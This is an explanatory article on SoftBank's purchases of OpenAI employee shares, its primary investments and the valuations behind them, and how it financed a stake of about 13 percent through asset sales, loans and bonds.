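# SoftBank's purchases of OpenAI employee shares and its growing stake in OpenAI

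## How does an employee share sale work, and how did SoftBank first buy into OpenAI?

SoftBank Group is a Japanese investment company that owns about 13 percent of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It first invested in September 2024, and by October 2026 it had put in $64.6 billion. Most of that money went to OpenAI in exchange for newly issued shares. A much smaller part went to current and former OpenAI employees, who sold their existing shares to SoftBank. In March 2025, however, shares bought from employees still made up most of SoftBank's stake.

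Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank and runs it as chairman and chief executive. The group has a telecoms business in Japan and controls the chip designer Arm, but it measures its performance mainly by net asset value, the value of its holdings minus debt. Net asset value reached a record ¥40.1 trillion in March 2026. SoftBank attributed the rise to Arm and OpenAI in *Fiscal 2025 in review*.

The OpenAI stake sits in SoftBank Vision Fund 2, an investment fund that SoftBank launched in 2019. Almost all the money in it is SoftBank's own. At the end of 2024, SoftBank had committed $63.2 billion of the fund's $65.8 billion, and a vehicle for SoftBank's management had committed the rest. By then the fund had a gross loss of $22.2 billion on $55.2 billion invested. In SoftBank's *FY25Q2 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025), chief financial officer Yoshimitsu Goto said SoftBank holds the stake there because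 the fund exists to buy minority holdings in private companies that investors expect to sell eventually, and OpenAI is one of these.

### What a "share" in OpenAI was

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. By the time SoftBank invested, the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, which took outside investors' money. A limited liability company like this has no ordinary stock. Its investors hold interests, and a contract sets who is paid from the profits, in what order and how much (the "waterfall"). Press reports still used the word "shares" and described staff as holding restricted stock units, which are promises of stock that an employee earns by staying for a set time.

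SoftBank described its own purchases more carefully. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), which set out the much larger investment it agreed in March 2025, calls what it was buying a "convertible interest right". This right would convert into preferred shares of a new company once OpenAI had replaced the waterfall with a normal share structure. The preferred shares would carry a 1x liquidation preference, meaning that in a sale or winding-up the holder gets its original money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. They would become common stock if the new company listed on a stock market.

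OpenAI restructured in October 2025, in what it called a recapitalisation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business. OpenAI has had shares in the usual sense only since then, so for earlier dates "share" is shorthand for an interest that its holder expected to become one.

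### New shares and existing shares

An investor can buy shares in a private company in two ways. In a primary round, the company issues new shares and receives the money. In a secondary sale, an existing holder sells shares and keeps the money, so the company's share count and bank balance don't change.

Suppose a company has 90 shares worth $10 each. Its pre-money valuation, which is its value before any new money comes in, is $900. It then sells 10 new shares to an investor for $100. The company now has 100 shares and an extra $100 in the bank, so its post-money valuation is $1,000, and the investor owns 10 percent. An employee with 9 shares used to own 10 percent of the company and now owns 9 percent, a drop called dilution. The employee hasn't lost any money, because the 9 shares are still worth $90.

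Now suppose the investor instead spends the same $100 on 10 shares that employees already hold. The company raises no money, still has 90 shares and is still worth $900. The investor owns 11.1 percent, slightly more than in the previous example, and the holders who did not sell keep their percentages.

OpenAI's figures follow the same arithmetic. Mathews (2024) reported in *IT'S OFFICIAL* that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, in a primary round led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of $157 billion. The pre-money figure circulating a few days earlier was $150 billion, and the difference is roughly the money raised. Confusing the two kinds of figure can overstate how much existing shares have gained. When OpenAI agreed its next round in March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a valuation of $300 billion, almost double October's $157 billion, but that included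 $40 billion of new money. SoftBank gave the pre-money figure as $260 billion, so the value of an existing share had risen by about two thirds, assuming that the number of shares had barely changed in between.

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. That price comes from a deal in which investors buy only a small part of the company, so no one pays the full valuation.

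### SoftBank's first $500 million

SoftBank first invested in OpenAI through the October 2024 primary round. Reuters' *SoftBank to invest $500 million in OpenAI, The Information reports* (2024) relayed a report, based on one unnamed source, that the Vision Fund would put in $500 million. Reuters had also reported that the round would take the form of convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into equity. SoftBank declined to comment, but within weeks its executives were discussing the investment openly. Goto told an earnings call that the price was "not high at all for us", according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Gets Boost From Vision Fund to Forge Big Bets in AI* (2024).

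Navneet Govil, chief financial officer of the Vision Funds, told Chowdhury in *One of OpenAI's biggest new investors explains* that SoftBank could have invested in OpenAI in 2023 at a $30 billion valuation, less than a fifth of the valuation at which it eventually invested. SoftBank's $500 million bought about 0.3 percent of the company and made up less than 8 percent of the round.

### The tender offer of late 2024

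According to a person who spoke to CNBC in November 2024, Son persistently asked for a larger stake after the October round, and this led to the next deal. It was a tender offer, an organised secondary sale in which eligible holders may sell at one set price during a fixed window. The reports named only one buyer, SoftBank Vision Fund 2. Both companies declined to comment, so the terms below come from unnamed sources. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024) gives the fullest account.

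The price was set in advance at $210 a share, which matched the $157 billion valuation of the October round. Each seller could accept or decline that price, and sellers did not bid against one another. Dividing the valuation by the price implies that OpenAI had roughly 750 million shares.

The offer was open to current and former employees who had held their stock units for at least two years. About 400 people qualified, at a company with more than 2,000 employees. The two-year requirement excluded all or nearly all employees who had joined after ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022.

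Each person could sell at most $10 million of vested stock, and SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion in total, or about 1 percent of the company. OpenAI put the stock eligible for sale at $2 billion, an average of $5 million per eligible person. Many of those people must therefore have had less than $10 million to sell.

Eligible holders could offer up to $2 billion of shares in a $1.6 billion sale, so OpenAI needed a rule for whose sales to limit if everybody wanted to sell. It gave priority to current employees, who could each sell up to the full $10 million regardless of demand, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million each. If every eligible holder had tried to sell the maximum, former employees would have been left with the entire $400 million of unsold shares.

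Shareholders had until December 24 to decide whether to sell. SoftBank would then buy the shares from those who chose to, and OpenAI would receive no new money.

OpenAI's earlier rules were harsher than the December limits, which favored current staff. CNBC reported that OpenAI used to decide who could take part in a sale, and that staff had grown worried about access to their money after reports that the company could claw back vested equity. According to Goldman, former employees who had joined competitors fared worst. In June 2024, OpenAI changed its policy and said that current and former employees could take part equally, but with the December limits it only partly kept that promise. One result was that three founders of its rival Anthropic (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021) seemed to qualify to sell shares to SoftBank. Anthropic would not tell Goldman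 whether any of its employees were taking part.

### Why a company allows it, and why an investor wants it

Staff at a private company may own valuable shares, but they normally can't turn them into cash until the company lists on a stock market or another company buys it. CNBC pointed out that OpenAI was not about to list and was too expensive for almost any buyer, so secondary sales were the only way for staff to cash out in the near future. Letting staff sell some of their stock helps to keep them, as Fortune (2025) noted in its coverage of a later OpenAI sale, and it eases the pressure on the company to list before it wants to. A two-year holding rule also helps to keep staff, because new recruits have to wait before selling any shares.

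The drawback for the company is that the investor's money goes to its employees. An unnamed source had confirmed to CNBC that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. But OpenAI had just closed the $6.6 billion round and arranged a $4 billion credit line, which gave it more than $10 billion to draw on. It could probably afford to let SoftBank's next $1.6 billion go to employees, and the sale didn't dilute its existing shareholders.

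The tender appealed to SoftBank because it could buy more shares quickly. In a primary round, the company decides how many shares to issue and how to divide them among investors, and SoftBank's portion in October had been $500 million. Less than three months later, the tender let SoftBank buy up to three times as much at the same share price, without waiting for OpenAI to raise money again.

The sellers also risked missing further price rises, and the price did keep rising. Based on the pre-money valuation in March 2025, an employee who sold at $210 a share in December gave up a gain of about two thirds in roughly three months.

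### What SoftBank had bought by March 2025

SoftBank says it invested $2.2 billion through Vision Fund 2 between September 2024 and the end of March 2025. Its annual report gives the same total for the financial year, without separating the October round from the purchases from staff. The reported amounts, the $500 million and a full $1.6 billion tender, add up to slightly less, at $2.1 billion.

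SoftBank dates its first investment in OpenAI to September 2024, while the press dates the same investment to October, because OpenAI announced the round on October 2. Vision Fund 2 invested $0.62 billion across all its companies between July and September, which is enough to include the $500 million. In the next three months the fund invested a total of $1.31 billion, including holdings that it took over from its parent. The tender was larger, at around $1.5 billion, so SoftBank must have booked part of it after the new year.

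Neither company appears to have published the final size of the tender. SoftBank agreed to buy $1.6 billion of shares, and CNBC reported "about $1.5 billion", but both figures date from before the window closed. Later articles that give $1.5 billion, such as one by Barchart, may be repeating CNBC.

A third purchase may fill the gap. According to The Information's *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* (2025), SoftBank bought about $240 million of stock from a small group of current and former employees in the spring of 2025. Whether that falls inside the $2.2 billion depends on when the deal closed, and the answer changes what is left for the tender:

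| Billions of dollars | Spring purchase inside the $2.2 billion | Spring purchase outside it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 round | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spring 2025 purchase | 0.24 | – |
| Late-2024 tender (what remains) | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| SoftBank's total to March 2025 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The middle column is more likely, because the other would mean that SoftBank bought more in the tender than the maximum it had reportedly agreed to. Clavel (2025), in *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO*, put the fund's total investment in OpenAI at $9.7 billion on May 31, 2025. At least $7.5 billion of that came from the first payment under the March agreement, according to SoftBank's *Consolidated Financial Report For the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2025* (2025). That leaves at most $2.2 billion, the same as at the end of March, which rules out a $240 million purchase in April or May. Either the deal closed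 by the end of March, or it closed in June and belongs with SoftBank's later purchases from staff. If it closed by the end of March, the tender raised a little under $1.5 billion, close to CNBC's figure and somewhat short of the $1.6 billion on offer. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and a disclosure from either company could overturn it.

Under either interpretation, more than three quarters of SoftBank's first $2.2 billion went to OpenAI's employees, and the rest went to OpenAI itself. At the $157 billion valuation, the full $2.2 billion would have bought about 1.4 percent of the company.

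## What did SoftBank buy from OpenAI employees in 2025, and what did the $500 billion price change?

SoftBank bought $2.5 billion of OpenAI shares from current and former employees in 2025. It paid $1.05 billion in August at a $300 billion valuation and $1.45 billion in October at a $500 billion valuation. The months and amounts come from SoftBank Group's *Q2 FY2025 Earnings Results* (2025). On SoftBank's investor call the same day, Govil confirmed purchases from employees of $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion, which are the same amounts rounded.

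In the news article *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, Clark (2025) reported on August 16 that SoftBank had recently closed a $1 billion purchase of employee shares at a $300 billion valuation. OpenAI was already discussing a sale at $500 billion by then, but an unnamed source told Clark that negotiations for SoftBank's cheaper deal had started earlier. SoftBank got about 0.35 percent of the company in August, and about 0.29 percent for a larger sum in October. The August sellers would have received two thirds more for the same shares if they had been able to wait and sell in October.

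SoftBank's accounts also help date the older $240 million purchase that Mascarenhas reported in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*. SoftBank invested $8.6 billion in OpenAI between April and September. The first payment of $7.5 billion under the March agreement and the August purchase account for all of that, so the $240 million deal must have closed by the end of March.

### The October sale

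OpenAI first planned to let staff sell about $6 billion of shares. It later raised the limit to $10.3 billion, according to Sharecast News (2025). By October 2, staff had sold about $6.6 billion, more than twice the total Mascarenhas gave for all staff sales from 2021 up to the $240 million deal.

Citing a person familiar with the deal, Ghaffary (2025) named five buyers in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*: Thrive Capital, SoftBank, the investment firm Dragoneer, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and the American asset manager T. Rowe Price. SoftBank paid $1.45 billion, about 22 percent of the total, and the other buyers paid the remaining $5.15 billion or so.

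The two-year holding rule from the late-2024 tender still applied, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Some companies let early investors sell part of their stakes in deals like this, but OpenAI's existing investors could not sell, so all of the buyers' money went to its staff.

The Wall Street Journal later published figures on the sellers, which The Decoder relayed in *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. More than 600 people sold shares. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request, and about 75 people sold the full amount. Those 75 therefore received about $2.25 billion, a third of the sale, while the other sellers received about $8 million each on average.

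OpenAI also benefited from the higher share price. It had been buying other companies with its own stock, including the software maker Statsig for $1.1 billion, and SiliconANGLE noted that a company with more valuable shares can issue fewer of them for each acquisition. Stock worth $1.1 billion is 0.37 percent of a company valued at $300 billion, but 0.22 percent of one valued at $500 billion.

### Competition for staff

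At the time of the sale, Meta was hiring OpenAI researchers for its new "superintelligence" team, and Ghaffary reported that it was offering pay packages of $100 million or more. Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, was among those who left for Meta in 2025.

The average seller made about $11 million in October, far less than Meta's largest offers. But the prospect of further sales made employees' remaining shares more attractive relative to a rival's salary.

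It's unclear how much this helped OpenAI keep people. Former employees could sell too, so people who had already earned their shares did not have to stay to sell them. The incentive to stay was stronger for people who still had stock to earn. An employee who has just received $30 million can also more easily afford to leave.

### Why did staff leave $3.7 billion unsold?

Staff sold only about 64 percent of the amount OpenAI had authorised for sale. Ghaffary's source suggested this could mean current and former employees were confident in the company's long-term future, and SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI staff interpreted it the same way.

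OpenAI's valuation had risen from $157 billion to $500 billion in a year, so anyone who had sold early had missed a large gain. People who expected the price to keep rising had good reason to keep their shares.

The $30 million limit per person may also explain the shortfall. About 75 people sold as much as OpenAI allowed, and some of them would probably have sold more, so the shares they kept don't show how confident they were in OpenAI. The $10.3 billion was also a ceiling, and none of the reports say that eligible staff could have reached it under the individual limit. If they couldn't, part of the shortfall was unavoidable. Some long-serving employees had also sold shares to SoftBank the previous year and may not have needed more cash.

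A lack of buyers is a less likely explanation. Investors had asked for the higher limit per person, which suggests they wanted more shares than staff could sell under the old limit. At $10 million each, 600 sellers could have sold only $6 billion of shares.

Without figures for how many people were eligible and how much they could have sold under the limits, the shortfall is weak evidence of staff confidence. Staff also sold more than OpenAI had originally planned, which could just as easily be read as eagerness to cash out.

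### How the sale repriced SoftBank's whole stake

The October buyers took only about 1.3 percent of OpenAI, but the price they paid changed the value of SoftBank's entire holding. SoftBank estimates the fair value of its OpenAI stake every quarter and counts any change as profit or loss. OpenAI has no stock market price, so a recent sale of its shares is the obvious basis for the estimate.

SoftBank used the October price in its accounts for September 30, even though the sale closed after that date. Kazuko Kimiwada, SoftBank's chief accounting officer, told analysts that it had started from the $500 billion level and then made an adjustment for risk. The results were as follows:

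| Billions of dollars | Invested by September 30 | Fair value on September 30 | Gain, April to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and similar interests already held | 10.8 | 18.5 | 6.6 |
| Right to invest another $22.5 billion | – | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Total | 10.8 | 26.5 | 14.6 |

The $14.6 billion gain was equivalent to ¥2,156.7 billion. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reports this as the gain for the half-year, and Reuters' *SoftBank Group's Q2 profit doubles to $16.6b on OpenAI gains* reports it as the gain for July to September. Both are right, because SoftBank recorded the whole gain in the second quarter of that half-year.

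OpenAI accounted for almost 60 percent of SoftBank's pre-tax profit in the half-year. SoftBank reported a net profit of ¥2.5 trillion for the July to September quarter, compared with the ¥207 billion average of three analysts' forecasts, according to Reuters. Vision Fund 2 gained $13.1 billion in the quarter, of which $12.8 billion came from OpenAI. SoftBank recorded the remaining $1.8 billion of its OpenAI gain outside the fund.

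SoftBank received no cash from this gain because it had not sold its OpenAI shares. More than half of the gain came from shares it had not yet bought.

### The right to buy at the old price

Under the March agreement, SoftBank could invest another $22.5 billion at the old valuation of $300 billion post-money. That would buy 7.5 percent of OpenAI. At a valuation of $500 billion, 7.5 percent is worth $37.5 billion, so on the simplest calculation SoftBank stood to gain $15 billion.

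Dilution partly explains why SoftBank valued the right at only $8 billion. An analyst on the November call had calculated that SoftBank's investments should give it about 12 percent of OpenAI by the end of the year, but SoftBank's figure was 11 percent. Govil explained that the calculation needed to include acquisitions such as io, a hardware start-up OpenAI had bought with $6.5 billion of its own shares. Reducing the $37.5 billion in the same proportion gives about $34 billion, which would be a gain of about $12 billion.

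The remaining $4 billion is probably the risk adjustment. On September 30, OpenAI had not yet completed its recapitalisation and SoftBank had not yet decided to go ahead with the $22.5 billion; both happened in October. Kimiwada told analysts that SoftBank would not need the adjustment in the next quarter, and Tom's Hardware reported a further OpenAI gain of $4.2 billion for October to December. The two figures are close, but the $4 billion is an estimate from rounded percentages, and Kimiwada did not say how large the adjustment was. SoftBank paid the $22.5 billion on December 26 (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025).

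### Why pay $500 billion when it could pay $300 billion?

SoftBank bought $1.45 billion of shares at the new price when it already had the right to buy about 15 times as much at the old one. When an analyst on the November call asked about high valuations across the AI industry, Goto said that SoftBank cares more about a company's strategic importance than about whether its valuation seems high, as long as SoftBank can afford the investment. He was not talking specifically about the October purchase, so SoftBank's motives for it can only be inferred.

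The simplest explanation for SoftBank's purchase of employee shares at the $500 billion price is that it wanted as many shares as it could get. But it was also passing $10 billion of the March round to other investors at the lower price, and it could have owned far more of OpenAI by keeping that part. It may not have been free to do so, since it had planned from the start to share the round, or able to afford it, since it was already selling assets and borrowing to pay for its own $30 billion.

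The higher price also mattered less to SoftBank than to an investor buying OpenAI shares for the first time. Across the October shares and the $22.5 billion investment, SoftBank paid an average valuation of about $307 billion, slightly more than for the investment alone. In return, it got more shares and helped OpenAI reward its staff, which had some value to SoftBank because it would soon have more than $34 billion invested in their work.

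SoftBank may also have wanted to support a price that would raise the value of the rest of its OpenAI stake. The purchase fits that motive, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### Did SoftBank help to set the price it profited from?

If OpenAI was really worth only $300 billion in October, SoftBank overpaid by about $580 million for its $1.45 billion of shares, but the same price helped produce a paper gain of $14.6 billion. A large existing shareholder therefore has less reason than a new investor to resist a high price.

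A paper gain also makes it easier for SoftBank to borrow. The company aims to keep its net debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings in normal times, so a higher value for OpenAI gives it room for more debt. But if the price is too high, the gain will disappear when SoftBank tries to sell, and SoftBank no longer has the $580 million in either case.

Atul Goyal, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, made a broader version of this criticism in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Helps Drive up Profits for Japanese Backer SoftBank*, he estimated that nearly 85 percent of the $70 billion in cash OpenAI had raised over the previous year came from SoftBank, and called the result a "self-reinforcing valuation loop". His estimate implies about $60 billion, which looks too high for money already paid, because SoftBank's total investment since 2024 passed that level only later in the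 year. He may have included money that SoftBank had promised but not yet paid.

Goyal's criticism also applies better to OpenAI's primary rounds than to the October sale. SoftBank led the March 2025 round and invested by far the most, so its own money did a lot to establish the $300 billion valuation. In October, other investors bought 78 percent of the shares, spending more than $5 billion at the same price SoftBank paid.

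Those investors were independent of SoftBank, but most also stood to gain from a high price. Thrive and Dragoneer already owned stakes in OpenAI, and MGX told Ghaffary that it had invested in several rounds. Their willingness to pay is still good evidence that SoftBank did not invent the price, though the evidence would be stronger if more of the money had come from investors with no existing OpenAI shares to revalue.

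SoftBank used the October price of employees' shares to value a holding that consisted mostly of rights to preferred shares. Preferred shares should be worth at least as much as employees' shares because they carry a liquidation preference, so in this respect the October price was a conservative basis for the valuation.

OpenAI's next primary round, in 2026, valued the company at $852 billion. Anyone who bought at $500 billion had a large paper gain within months, which counts against the idea that the October buyers overpaid. But SoftBank put another $30 billion into OpenAI in 2026, so it was partly responsible for the higher price.

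## How did the stake reach about 13 percent, and how did SoftBank pay for it?

SoftBank built most of its stake through two agreements with OpenAI, signed in March 2025 and February 2026. Under each, it paid OpenAI $30 billion for new shares. The last column of the table gives the percentage of OpenAI that each payment bought, before later share issues diluted it.

| Date | Amount (billions of dollars) | Valuation (billions of dollars) | Type | Share of OpenAI bought |
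|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | 2.2 | 157 for most of it | Primary round and purchases from employees | about 1.4% |
| April 2025 | 7.5 | 260 pre-money, 300 post-money | Primary round | 2.5% |
| August 2025 | 1.05 | 300 | Purchase from employees | 0.35% |
| October 2025 | 1.45 | 500 | Purchase from employees | 0.29% |
| December 26, 2025 | 22.5 | 260 pre-money, 300 post-money | Primary round | 7.5% |
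| April 1, 2026 | 10 | 730 pre-money, 852 post-money | Primary round | 1.2% |
| July 1, 2026 | 10 | 730 pre-money, 852 post-money | Primary round | 1.2% |
| October 1, 2026 | 10 | 730 pre-money, 852 post-money | Primary round | 1.2% |

The amounts add up to $64.7 billion, while SoftBank's own total is $64.6 billion; the difference could be rounding. Purchases from employees in 2025, excluding a $240 million purchase that spring, make up 3.9 percent of the total. Including the late-2024 tender, estimated at $1.46 billion, raises that to 6.1 percent, and adding the spring purchase raises it to 6.5 percent.

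### The same money at two prices

In March 2025 SoftBank committed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion, with $10 billion of that set aside for co-investors. The co-investors wanted more, and SoftBank Group reported that they ultimately contributed $11 billion, bringing the round to $41 billion.

Under the agreement, SoftBank paid $7.5 billion of the first $10 billion in April 2025 and owed another $22.5 billion in December, at the same price, if OpenAI completed its restructuring.

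SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives a pre-money valuation of $730 billion for the second agreement, 46 percent above the valuation in the October 2025 employee sale. SoftBank agreed to buy $30 billion of preferred shares at that valuation, in three equal payments over six months. A stock market listing could have brought the later payments forward. The $30 billion bought 3.5 percent of OpenAI, compared with 10 percent for SoftBank's first $30 billion.

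### From 12 percent to 11, and then to 13

In 2025, SoftBank bought 0.64 percent of OpenAI from employees, on top of the 10 percent from the March agreement. It also still had its earliest shares, which the 2025 round had diluted from 1.4 percent to about 1.2 percent. The three holdings add up to almost 12 percent, in line with the analyst's figure from November 2025. SoftBank itself counted 11 percent.

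The io acquisition, which Govil cited on SoftBank's November call, accounts for only part of the gap. At a $300 billion valuation, $6.5 billion of new shares would reduce a stake of 11.9 percent to about 11.6 percent. SoftBank's later valuation of its holding implies a stake of about 10.9 percent, assuming it valued its shares at the $730 billion price. The remaining 0.7 percentage points probably come from other share issues, such as stock for employees and smaller acquisitions, but Govil did not give a breakdown.

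The 2026 round diluted SoftBank's existing stake again. The difference between the pre-money and post-money valuations is $122 billion, so the new shares made up 14.3 percent of the enlarged company. If SoftBank had bought none of them, its stake would have fallen from 11 percent to 9.4 percent. It bought 3.5 percent for $30 billion, which brought its stake to 12.9 percent, or "approximately 13%" in its announcement. Nearly half of the $30 billion went to offset the dilution.

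### Is SoftBank the largest outside shareholder?

SoftBank is the largest outside shareholder by money invested, but Microsoft owns a larger percentage.

When OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in October 2025, it announced that Microsoft held about 27 percent and the OpenAI Foundation about 26 percent. Employees, former employees and all other investors, including SoftBank, held the remaining 47 percent. The right-hand column below gives estimated holdings after SoftBank's last payment, assuming that Microsoft and the Foundation received no new shares in the 2026 round.

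| Holder | October 2025 | October 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% |
| SoftBank (the 2025 figure includes the December payment) | 11% | 13% |
| Employees and all other investors together | 36% | 42% |

SoftBank is third among the named holders. Employees as a group may own more than SoftBank, but OpenAI's announcement did not separate them from the smaller investors. SoftBank would still be third if the estimates for Microsoft and the Foundation were off by a percentage point or two, because both are far ahead of it.

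The investors rank very differently by amount invested. SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion, while Microsoft committed about $13 billion, most of it years earlier and at far lower valuations. Amazon committed up to $50 billion in the 2026 round, also less than SoftBank's total. On these figures, Microsoft paid less than $600 million for each percentage point it now owns, and SoftBank paid about $5 billion.

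### What the stake is worth

At the end of March 2026, SoftBank valued its OpenAI holding at $79.6 billion, against a cost of $34.6 billion. By the end of September, the value was $99.6 billion and the cost $54.6 billion, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of SoftBank's November results. The $20 billion increase in value came from new investment by SoftBank, and the paper gain stayed at about $45 billion.

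A year earlier, the same two quarters had brought a gain of $14.6 billion. No new deal repriced OpenAI between April and September 2026, which explains the difference. SoftBank seems to have kept the price from the 2026 round, since its September value for the stake equals 11.7 percent of $852 billion. Adding the October payment at cost gives $109.6 billion, or 12.9 percent of $852 billion, which agrees with the stake worked out above.

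SoftBank had no new gain from OpenAI in the July to September quarter and lost ¥1.12 trillion, while analysts had, on average, expected a profit of ¥129 billion. It wrote off $3.7 billion on a US data centre project, and the shares of Arm, Intel and the South Korean retailer Coupang fell.

SoftBank would break even on its OpenAI shares, before interest, at a valuation of about $500 billion. That is 41 percent below the valuation in the 2026 round and close to the valuation at which investors bought employees' shares in October 2025.

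OpenAI's next valuation may be much higher. People familiar with its latest funding round told Reuters that it valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026). Goto would not discuss the terms and said there would probably be news before the end of December. SoftBank's holding would rise to about $160 billion if $1.25 trillion is the pre-money figure, and by less if it is the post-money figure.

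### Asset sales and the first loans

SoftBank Vision Fund 2 holds the shares, but its parent, SoftBank Group, raises the money. For the April 2025 payment, SoftBank Group took out a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with longer-term funding or repay by selling assets. Goto told analysts that SoftBank had a year to replace the loan, according to SoftBank Group's *2026 年３月期第 1 四半期決算 Global Conference Call 質疑応答録* (2025).

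The December payment was three times as large, and SoftBank sold assets to help cover it. In October 2025 it sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.83 billion, and Jiji Press reported that part of the proceeds would go into OpenAI. The full proceeds would have covered about a quarter of the $22.5 billion payment. SoftBank also sold shares in the mobile operator T-Mobile US during 2025.

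SoftBank needed cash, above all for OpenAI, and borrowing all of it would have pushed its debt too high relative to its assets. Goto said the Nvidia sale did not reflect a change in SoftBank's view of Nvidia. The sales moved money from publicly traded shares into OpenAI shares, which have no public market.

SoftBank also borrowed against its stake in Arm. It increased a margin loan, which is a loan secured on shares, from $13.5 billion to $20 billion, and the banks did not ask for any more Arm shares as security. In September 2026 it raised the loan to about $25 billion.

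SoftBank Group's total interest-bearing debt rose from ¥18.0 trillion in March 2025 to ¥24.7 trillion in March 2026, according to its *Financial Report 2026* (2026). Over the same year, the Vision Funds' investments doubled in value to ¥23.5 trillion. The debt figure includes subsidiaries such as the Japanese telecoms business, and SoftBank was also buying other companies, so OpenAI explains only part of the increase in debt.

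### The $40 billion bridge facility

SoftBank relied much more on debt in 2026. On March 27 it arranged to borrow up to $40 billion from JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives a repayment date of March 25, 2027, and lists no collateral, so the banks had no claim on particular assets if SoftBank failed to pay.

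SoftBank borrowed the entire April payment from this facility on the day it was due, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It did the same in July, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). By September it had drawn $30 billion, $10 billion more than the two payments required. The extra money probably went to general corporate purposes, which the agreement also allowed.

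SoftBank repaid the facility six months early. It had already repaid $4.1 billion, and SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) set September 15 as the repayment date for the remaining $25.9 billion.

SoftBank was taking on new debt around the time of the early repayment. A week earlier it had agreed a two-year loan of $11.87 billion with about 20 banks, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (Business Standard, 2026). SoftBank declined to comment, but Reuters later listed a loan of the same size among SoftBank's borrowings for the quarter. Bloomberg also mentioned a $10 billion margin loan backed by OpenAI shares. Together the two loans come to $21.9 billion, most of what SoftBank repaid, although SoftBank did not say in its repayment notice where the money came from.

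SoftBank paid for the October investment with bonds. In late September it announced foreign-currency bonds worth about ¥1.76 trillion, its largest offering of this kind, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*. It then cancelled the rest of the bridge facility.

SoftBank replaced a loan due in March 2027 with debts that mostly fall due later. That gives it more time to repay, which became more valuable when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. It also has to pay interest for longer. SoftBank's financing costs more than doubled to ¥462 billion in the July to September quarter, 60 percent of the total for the previous financial year.

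### The loan secured on OpenAI shares

Banks were much warier of lending against the OpenAI stake itself. Stanciuc's (2026) account of the negotiations, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*, relies on press reports based on unnamed sources. SoftBank first sought $10 billion in the spring of 2026. In May it cut the target to as little as $6 billion because several lenders were reluctant to price a loan against shares that have no market price. In July it sought $10 billion again, this time offering a corporate guarantee. By mid-September Bloomberg was listing a loan of that size among SoftBank's recent borrowings.

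SoftBank pledged some of its OpenAI shares as collateral. Stanciuc and Bloomberg do not say how many, and nothing in their accounts suggests that it pledged the whole stake. The loan equals about a tenth of the holding's September value, but lenders normally want collateral worth much more than the loan. If they lent 40 cents for each dollar of shares, for example, SoftBank would have had to pledge $25 billion of shares, a quarter of the holding.

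Under the guarantee, SoftBank would have to pay the difference from its other resources if those shares were worth less than the debt. The $40 billion bridge facility was not secured by OpenAI shares, and the roughly $25 billion margin loan is secured by Arm shares.

The reports leave out the terms that determine what would happen if OpenAI's value fell. In a typical margin loan, the borrower must add collateral or repay part of the debt once the shares fall below an agreed level, and the lender may sell the shares if the borrower does neither. Both sides can check the share price of a listed company such as Arm every day, but OpenAI's changes only when someone agrees a deal, so the contract needs another way to measure a fall. A lender that seized OpenAI shares might also struggle to sell them. These difficulties help explain why the banks wanted a guarantee.

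### SoftBank's debt limits

SoftBank's main answer to worries about its borrowing is a limit on its loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt as a share of the value of its holdings. The limit is 25 percent in normal times and 35 percent in an emergency. SoftBank also promises to hold enough cash to repay all bonds due in the next two years. Goto told analysts in November 2025 that the two rules matter equally, because a company that runs out of cash can default no matter how much its investments are worth.

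SoftBank's reported ratio of net debt to the value of its holdings fell in the first half of 2026. It was 20.6 percent at the end of December, according to AlphaSense's *SoftBank Group Corp. Earnings*, and 13.0 percent in the April to June results, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary*. Net asset value was ¥72.3 trillion in those results, which implies net debt of about ¥10.8 trillion and holdings of about ¥83 trillion. With the same debt, the holdings could have lost 48 percent of their value before the ratio reached 25 percent.

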